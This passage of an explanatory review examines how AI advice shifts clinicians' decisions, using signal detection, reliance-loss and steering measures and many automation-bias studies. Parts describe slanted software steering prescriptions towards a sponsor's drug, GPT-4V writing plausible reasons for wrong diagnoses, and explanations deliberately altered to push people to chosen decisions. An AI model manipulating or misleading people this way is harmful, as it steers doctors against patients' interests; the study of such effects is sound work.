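If the doctor had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% before the software arrived, her d′ was 1.7 and her c was 0. If she now has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 34%, her d′ is still 1.7 but her c has fallen to −0.4. She can tell the patients apart as well as before but needs less evidence to say yes, so training her to read X-rays better would not address the problem.

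*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found this kind of shift in an experiment with 290 members of the public. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that received recommendations had a lower threshold than the group without help, and the drop was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. The group with tools but no recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. People who knew more about the task had better discrimination but were no less prone to the shift. The experiment shows that advice can change which mistakes people make without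 significantly changing their overall accuracy, but because the task was a word puzzle, the size of the shift is a poor guide to its size in medicine.

The same theory can describe how people judge the advice itself, with accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical. When the AI's advice contradicted someone's first answer, people accepted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Putting these rates into the formulas gives a d′ of only 0.4, meaning people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of 0.6, meaning they were reluctant to accept any. Berger and colleagues conclude that both weaknesses reduced accuracy.

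Signal detection needs many cases with known answers. Its formulas don't give a usable number when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, and they assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width. A lower threshold is sometimes correct. If a disease kills quickly and its treatment is harmless, doctors should treat on weak evidence.

### Comparison with the best possible use of the advice

The measures so far treat every mistaken reliance as equally serious. Guo and colleagues instead ask how much better someone could have done with the same information. They first define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, which for the dermatologists is the 11% switch fraction. They then compare four scores:

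- The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the human's own answer.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case, using everything that the person could see.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach with the person's actual reliance level.
- The actual score is what the person achieved.

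Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose a doctor alone gets 70 of 100 scans right and the AI gets 80. The baseline is the higher score, 80. The AI is better on sharp scans and the doctor on blurred ones, and someone who used this perfectly to decide when to follow the AI would get 90. The doctor follows the AI too often, and anyone who followed it that often could get at most 85. She gets 82. Each loss is divided by 10, the gap between the baseline and 90. Her reliance loss, from following the AI too often, is (90 − 85) / 10 = 0.5, and her discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong scans, is (85 − 82) / 10 = 0.3.

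This distinction led Guo and colleagues to reinterpret an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI help. The original researchers thought explanations had failed to improve results because the explanations made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on it too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped little.

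The method requires the person's own first answer and a choice between exactly two recommendations, but a doctor can take a third course or follow half the advice. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different, because an ideal decision-maker fitted to past data may be credited with knowledge that nobody could have had. Someone must also decide how many points each outcome is worth. If the score is one point for each right decision, a mistake that makes money for a sponsor counts the same as one that does not.

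### Why accuracy misses manipulation

Accuracy has the same weakness. In an invented example, doctors make 200 decisions about whether to prescribe a sponsor's drug, which is right for 100 of the patients and wrong for the other 100. With neutral software, the doctors make 40 errors: they prescribe the drug to 20 patients who should not have it and withhold it from 20 who should. With slanted software, they also make 40 errors, but they wrongly prescribe the drug 35 times and wrongly withhold it only 5 times.

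| | Neutral software | Slanted software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors favouring the drug | 20 | 35 |
| Errors against the drug | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Prescriptions for the drug | 100 | 130 |

An evaluation that reported only accuracy would rate the two programs as equally good, even though doctors prescribe 30% more of the drug with the slanted one. Signal detection shows how this can happen. Compared with the neutral software, the slanted software helps doctors tell the two groups of patients apart (d′ rises from 1.7 to 2.0), but it also makes them readier to prescribe (the threshold falls from 0 to −0.6). With a d′ of 2.0 and an unbiased threshold, they would make about 31 errors instead of 40, so the lower threshold cancels the whole improvement.

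*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* makes the broader point that researchers often confuse how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are. To detect steering, they need to count the decisions that go the way the advice pushes:

Target-option rate = decisions for the target option / all decisions

Steering effect = target-option rate with the suspect advice − target-option rate in a matched control

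In the example, the target-option rate is 65% with the slanted software and 50% with the neutral software, so the steering effect is 15 percentage points. Ideally, researchers assign doctors to the two groups at random and give the control group the same patients, the same screen and equally accurate advice whose errors do not favour the drug. A control group without any software would be less informative, because even honest advice may change how often doctors prescribe a drug.

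This measure works even when no choice is wrong. In the experiment on adverts and language models, the steering effect was 12.6 percentage points, though most of the drugs were acceptable. The measure would also rise if the advice pushed doctors towards a drug they had been wrong to neglect, so researchers have to look at the errors too. They also have to know or guess the target option in advance. For a sycophantic chatbot, they would instead have to count how often it moves doctors further towards their own first opinion.

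Detecting a small effect requires a large study. The paid opioid alert raised long-acting opioid claims by about 6%. A similar relative increase in the example would raise the target-option rate from 50% to 53%. Researchers would need more than 4,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, and even more if each doctor made several of the decisions.

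### Why not ask doctors whether they trust the software?

People often follow advice that they say they distrust, so a questionnaire can misjudge their reliance, although it would be much simpler than these methods. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel. Each read 21 vignettes with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI, and the AI's advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. They accepted or rejected the recommendation, then rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it, and only then learned whether it was right.

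After adjustment for differences between people and cases, participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on average than right ones. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and failed to accept 16% of the right ones (112 of 680). Those 112 include 26 cases with no recorded answer, at least some of them because a 45-second limit ran out. Excluding all missing answers, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of right ones.

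The participants did notice something about the wrong advice and accepted it much less often than right advice, but a questionnaire would have given little hint that they still accepted half of it. The study does not show that people knowingly accepted advice they thought was wrong, because it compares averages across the whole group. The participants also never gave a diagnosis of their own first, so, as with every agreement rate, some of them may have accepted a wrong recommendation because they would have made the same mistake anyway. The sample was small and mostly nurses, and nobody checked their credentials.

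The link between attitudes and behaviour is also weak in larger studies. Among the dermatologists, stated trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger link, but people's own account of their reliance still explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI. A hospital could survey its doctors, find them suitably sceptical, and still not know what they do when the software is wrong.

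## How far does wrong advice move doctors' decisions?

The most direct test of wrong advice from a chatbot is a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025; published in *NEJM AI* in 2026). In the trial, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. The other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six vignettes. The errors were in fixed text, with no back-and-forth argument and no tailoring to the individual doctor.

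Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify* (2025), one of the trial's two public registrations, explains how answers were scored. For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Physicians who did not know the doctor's group then scored the answers. The university's other registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

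Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given advice that included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The diagnosis that doctors considered most likely was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the planted errors did not affect the other three, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the difference may have been larger among doctors who read the bad advice.

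It is harder to say how much of this gap is harm, because both groups had a chatbot, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Suppose the doctors would have scored 80% on their own. Then good advice raised their score by about 5 points, and the flawed set lowered it by about 7. If they would have scored only 74%, the flawed set did almost no harm, and the gap comes mainly from good advice helping the other group. In an American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only 2 points. If good advice helped as little in Pakistan, most of the gap is harm, but the two trials used different doctors and cases.

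All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output. The course did not prevent the effect, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have reduced it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard on 72 doctors with AI training.

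### Wrong marks and missing marks on mammograms

An earlier experiment found a much larger drop among radiologists. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image, the researchers showed a category that supposedly came from an AI system but that they had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

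| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases would have concluded that the inexperienced ones were as good as the experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a wrong suggestion that overstated how suspicious the breast was, a mistake that leads to unnecessary further tests.

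Nobody read these mammograms without suggestions, so the drop of up to 60 points is ambiguous in the same way as the gap in Pakistan. It combines the effect of wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones. Some of it may also reflect harder images, though difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the National Health Service's breast-screening programme interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, read the same cases with a commercial AI product. The product's errors were genuine, but the researchers had chosen cases on which it often failed. It had missed 14 cancers and marked something suspicious in 14 healthy women.

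For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The software had only left these images unmarked, and the readers apparently took this as a sign that nothing was there. Eye tracking also showed that their gaze paused slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Median specificity, the share of healthy women whom a reader correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one healthy woman whose images the software marked in three places, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may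 dismiss false marks and recommend that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers.

However, dismissing a false mark would only return readers to their unaided performance. A low score may have reassured those who would otherwise have called the woman back. Readers may also have become less ready to call anything suspicious by the second round (a higher threshold, in signal detection terms), which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. The study cannot rule this out because everyone read without AI first and with AI second.

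### Doctors who mostly held their ground

The study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues shows how much doctors' unaided answers matter when measuring the effect of advice. If we compare only the final answers, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists, accuracy appears to fall from 70% after right advice to 44% after wrong advice, a drop of 27 points before rounding. But the dermatologists' first answers were already right for 67% of the lesions on which the software was right and only 51% of those on which it was wrong, which happened to be harder. Only about 10 points of the apparent drop came after the advice, when right advice raised accuracy from 67% to 70% and wrong advice lowered it from 51% to 44%.

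These dermatologists used the software very little. Their average accuracy rose by one percentage point, from 64% to 65%, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 17. A dermatologist who copied the AI on every lesion would have scored 79%, and the researchers had told them it was 80% accurate. More experienced dermatologists relied on it slightly less, but there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy gains between those with over five years of experience and their juniors.

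Specialists may have less to gain from advice. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI help improved diagnosis at every level of training, but least for dermatologists and most for non-dermatologists. Showing the advice only as a position on a slider probably mattered too.

A randomised study of family doctors in Spain also measured how often doctors make the same mistake as the software without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant listened and suggested likely diagnoses, which the doctor could see in only some of the consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time,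 compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not.

A study without the hidden condition might have reported that doctors followed wrong advice in over half of cases. The advice accounts for at most 17 percentage points of that, and even this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three, from 62.3% to 74.6%. That gain may overstate the assistant's benefit, because the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and at least one researcher is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

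Doctors resisted bad advice most strongly in the study with the most realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician chose a dose of fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. The recommendations were dangerous for two of the six patients. Finally, the experimenters asked whether the physician would stop the AI if it were about to give the recommended doses automatically.

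The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion, they stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe ones, which left about 6 of 76 that nobody stopped or queried. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind, and this succeeded 5% of the time.

The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the physicians look better at catching errors than they are. Less reassuringly, the physicians' weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, so a physician could refuse to let the machine give the dose it recommended and still adjust her own dose towards it. If she moved the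 same proportion of the way towards an extreme dose as towards a sensible one, she changed the treatment more.

### Setting the harm against the gain

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded both the harm from bad advice and the gain from good advice, so the two can be compared. They built CORA, an assistant that looks up passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers with citations. They asked 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources and could change their own answer.

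The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance was 64.3%. Relative self-reliance was 64.6%, which means the physicians abandoned a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA contradicted it. Nearly all of those who switched to a wrong answer thought a citation supported it.

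The researchers planted no errors in CORA's advice. Their counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions (12.5%). In those decisions, the physicians changed 17 right answers to wrong ones and corrected none of their wrong answers, so their accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 6 right ones, which raised their accuracy by 16.1 points.

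Advice moved the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues much less, whether it was right or wrong. After right advice, they changed 139 wrong answers to right and 6 right answers to wrong in 4,237 decisions, a net gain of 3.1 percentage points. After wrong advice, they changed 82 right answers to wrong and 3 wrong answers to right in 1,115 decisions, a net loss of 7.1 points. On average, wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as right advice raised it. The software helped overall only because it was right nearly four times as often as it was wrong.

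If e is the share of advice that is wrong, the overall change in accuracy is:

Net effect = (1 − e) × gain from right advice − e × loss from wrong advice

The software in that study was wrong on 5 of 24 lesions, so e was 0.21. The net effect was 0.79 × 3.1 − 0.21 × 7.1, or about +1 point, which matches the observed improvement. The net effect reaches zero when e is 3.1 / (3.1 + 7.1), or roughly 0.31, so these dermatologists would have done better without the software if more than about 31% of its advice had been wrong. For the physicians using CORA, the break-even point is about 47%.

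| Share of advice that is wrong | Net effect, dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | Net effect, physicians with CORA (Chanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.6 points | +14.4 points |
| 10% | +2.1 | +12.7 |
| 20% | +1.1 | +9.2 |
| 30% | +0.1 | +5.8 |
| 40% | −1.0 | +2.3 |
| 50% | −2.0 | −1.2 |

The physicians using CORA lost more than the dermatologists from each piece of wrong advice, but they gained about five times as much from right advice, so relying heavily on CORA helped them on average. By this measure they should have relied on it even more, since copying every answer would have scored 87.5%.

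The two columns are not a fair comparison of the tools, because the physicians, questions and scoring rules all differed. No group reconsidered without help, so some of the improvement with CORA may have come from taking a second look at the question. The table also keeps gain and loss constant as the error rate changes, but doctors would probably start to ignore the software if they kept catching mistakes, and might stop checking it if they hardly ever caught one.

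The formula measures accuracy but not who profits from mistakes, and a sponsor needs only a few well-chosen errors to profit. Suppose that physicians who respond as they did to CORA make 1,000 decisions with software that gives wrong advice in 50 of them, always in favour of the sponsor's drug. They would make about 144 more right decisions than without the software, but about nine patients would wrongly receive the sponsor's drug because of it.

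### From the experiment to the clinic

Most of these experiments contained far more wrong advice than a doctor would expect to meet at work.

| Study | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors | 50% in the flawed group | Planted |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 mammogram readers | 47% | The tool's own, in selected cases |
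| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive-care physicians | 33% | Planted |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% after the first ten images | Planted |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 21% | Planted |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | 12.5% | The tool's own |

Researchers have a practical reason for using high error rates in experiments. If a tool is wrong once in a hundred cases, a doctor who reads 40 of them will probably see no errors. But a high error rate exaggerates the total damage, and it could make doctors either more or less likely to follow each wrong recommendation. Frequent errors may make participants suspicious, in which case a rare error in an otherwise reliable tool would be more likely to mislead doctors than the experiments suggest.

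*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. The best model gave advice that could cause severe harm in about one case in 12, and the worst did so in more than one in five. These rates are not directly comparable with the share of wrong diagnoses in an experiment, and newer models probably do better. The best models made fewer harmful errors than ten generalist physicians working without AI.

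Planted errors differ from the software's own errors in kind as well as frequency. Wu and colleagues found that 77% of the severely harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a vital test. Planted errors are mostly wrong statements or wrong doses, which a doctor can check against what she knows. When the advice leaves something out, she has no wrong statement to check, and the results for readers who missed unmarked cancers suggest that omissions can be at least as dangerous.

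Real errors also tend to fall on hard cases. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians on their own correctly answered 73% of the questions that CORA got right, but only 52% of those it got wrong. Doctors are more likely to catch obvious errors that experimenters plant in easy cases than errors the software makes itself.

No patient is harmed if a doctor gets a vignette wrong, so some participants may accept advice that they would check for a real patient. Others may be more careful than usual, because they know that researchers are watching and no other patients are waiting. Even the physicians in the simulated intensive-care ward had no time pressure and knew that the patient was a mannequin.

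The studies are also small. The main result from Pakistan comes from 22 doctors in each group and only six vignettes, so a different six might have given a noticeably different figure. The estimate of how often physicians resisted CORA's wrong answers comes from 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. Even hundreds of decisions give a less precise estimate when they come from a handful of doctors, because one unusually gullible or stubborn doctor contributes many of them.

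Evidence from real patients is scarcer, but it also shows clinicians following wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary blood thinners and heart-rhythm drugs.

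## Which features of the advice make doctors defer to it?

Wrong advice had little effect on some groups of doctors and badly misled others. The doctors and the cases differed, and so did the way the software presented its advice. A designer decides whether a recommendation comes with reasons, whether it appears before the doctor has formed her own view, how many options it names, and whether it tells her what to do or only points something out. These choices can change how many doctors follow a recommendation without changing the recommendation itself, so anyone who controls them could use them to steer doctors' decisions.

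### Do explanations expose errors?

An explanation of the software's advice may be a heat map that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software, a set of similar images, or a paragraph of text. The usual argument for explanations is that they let doctors catch mistakes. If a doctor can see that the software diagnosed pneumonia because of a shadow cast by a rib, she can ignore the diagnosis. Regulators have called for explanations partly for this reason.

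In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested how AI predictions, with and without explanations, affected diagnoses by clinicians who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. With a standard model and image-based explanations, accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' baseline, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the drop.

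*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared written explanations with other kinds. In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 skin marks was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The software classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. All four groups saw the software's prediction and its confidence, and three also saw an explanation.

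| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations moved people further towards the software's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Both the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice were about one and a half times as large as with the bare prediction. If the explanations had helped people to spot errors, the loss would have shrunk. Because the gain and the loss grew by similar amounts, the share of wrong advice at which the software would stop being useful hardly changed, from 37% with the bare prediction to 39% with the written explanation.

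This is partly because of how the researchers produced the explanations. One program made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave that diagnosis, right or wrong, to GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, and asked it only for reasons. GPT-4V rarely invented anything. For one harmless mole that the first program had called melanoma, it wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a warning sign of melanoma. The mole was unusual enough to make the sentence plausible. When the software was right, the written explanations outperformed heat maps and similar images most clearly where dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, so the lay participants were apparently not judging their quality.

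### Did expertise protect the physicians?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions from a photograph alone. The software was right in nine or ten of the 12 cases on average. The physicians' first-named diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the software and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by about 26 points and the prediction with a written explanation by about 18, although that difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it.

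Wrong advice turned few correct diagnoses into wrong ones, mainly because physicians' accuracy started at only 11.5%. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the software's wrong diagnosis followed bad advice completely, but her score stayed the same. Both universities' accounts of the study nevertheless present the result as resilience. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls expertise a firewall, and Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that incorrect assistance did not trip clinicians up.

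A comparison with 320 medical students gives somewhat better evidence that experience helps. The students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the software more, whether it was right or wrong.

With the software's help, the physicians included the right diagnosis among their three about 60% of the time but put it first only 33% of the time. Many of them probably added the software's suggestion to their list without fully accepting it, which the score for first-named diagnoses does not capture.

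Written explanations did have one clear benefit for the physicians, making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was only 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the benefit held even when the software was wrong. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be mistaken can order another test or ask a colleague. Among the public, however, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the software was wrong.

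Explanations have had small effects on specialists' accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI prediction alone raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the influential parts of the image as well raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. That gain was significant, but only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations, and 20 did worse.

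Explanations may change doctors' attitudes more reliably than they change diagnostic accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust in the software and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

### Reasons written to order

It is easy to get a language model to defend a diagnosis, and its explanation can persuade doctors to accept that diagnosis. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave GPT-3.5 patients' complaints and the diagnoses doctors had recorded, and told it to explain why they matched. Three experienced doctors then judged more than 470 of these diagnoses twice, first with the explanation and later without it. In 125 judgements, a doctor accepted the diagnosis only with the explanation,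 and in 35, only without it.

This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the difference, because there were only three doctors and the round with explanations always came first. The doctors' checks of the explanations are more informative. Among 388 diagnoses that all three accepted, at least one doctor found a fault in 30% of the explanations, but two or more did so in only 5%. Umerenkov and colleagues note that objections from a single doctor were often valid, so a doctor reading alone would have missed many of the faults.

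In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) built a statistical model of how people combine a recommendation with the reasons given for it, then used the model to alter the explanations so that people would move towards a decision the researchers had chosen. The method worked for both helpful and harmful aims, and people often noticed nothing odd. The participants were not doctors and the tasks were not medical, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown. An auditor who checked only the software's recommendations would miss influence exerted through the explanations.

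### Before or after the doctor decides

A hospital can show a doctor a sepsis score before she meets the patient or only after she has recorded her own impression. Psychologists expect the score to influence her more if she sees it before meeting the patient, because of anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay close to whatever a person saw first.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other group recorded their own answers, then saw the AI's and could revise.

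The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answer when the AI disagreed. In those cases they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which suggests that committing to an answer made them less open to advice in general. They rated the AI as less useful, but they did not take longer to do the task.

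Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were therefore less likely to adopt its errors, but also less likely to use it to correct their own. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so the group that saw its answers immediately did slightly better. With less accurate software, that group would presumably have done worse.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. In the AI-first groups, participants answered with the diagnosis on screen, then again after the researchers had hidden it. In the other groups, they answered alone and then with the AI. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy among the public or the physicians, although the results are often cited as showing that physicians lose their resilience when they see the AI's answer first.

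Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was correct. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer was shown first. They also report that this order led to worse outcomes in both populations when the AI was wrong.

The 19-point figure needs caution because it amounts to three or four people. The 153 physicians were spread over eight groups of about 19 each. The label is also a poor measure of deference in such a hard task. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right in any case. If the AI is wrong in two or three of her cases, she has a 70% to 80% chance of getting all of them wrong too, and she would be labeled deferential if she got any other case right. This problem also affects the study's finding that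 deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice, because people who know less are more likely to get wrong the cases that the AI gets wrong, whether or not they defer to it.

The two experiments provide stronger evidence that early advice increases agreement than that it worsens decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. If most advice is good, showing it early may help on average, but early placement is also the most valuable to a sponsor.

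### One recommendation or several options

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that giving doctors a single recommendation did better than looser formats, such as a choice of options, which are meant to protect doctors' judgement. They tested the formats with 228 US critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

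The software advises on fluids and vasopressors. It finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died. When the researchers compared its recommendations with what clinicians had done for 6,928 past patients, treatment that matched the recommendations was associated with better outcomes overall. That advantage disappeared for the patients about whom a doctor is most likely to want advice, those with abnormal results in many organ systems and those whose plausible treatments differed greatly.

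The researchers wrote six vignettes about such patients. Each physician read four to six of them and chose a treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. They saw the same kind of advice with every vignette except one, picked at random, which came with no advice. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every option without seeing the software's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

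| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if she had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation chose significantly better than those given options to avoid. No format was significantly better than no advice, although the single recommendation came fairly close (P = 0.08). The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is striking. Although the recommendations were mostly poor, the physicians who received them did at least as well as physicians deciding alone.

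The doctors considered the software's advice without always following it. The treatments formed a grid, arranged by amount of fluid and number of vasopressors, so doctors could choose a plan one step away from the recommended one. Suppose the software recommends more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor for a patient with a weak heart. The doctor thinks this much fluid is dangerous, but the advice prompts her to look again at his blood pressure, and she decides to give less than a litre. She has rejected the recommendation but was still influenced by it, which Sivaraman and colleagues call advice adaptation.

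When the recommendation was poor, the share of physicians who chose a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with it. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, presumably because more physicians chose the recommended plan itself. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is too large to be. With poor advice, the neighbouring plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. One participant wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient", because it felt like being watched and judged.

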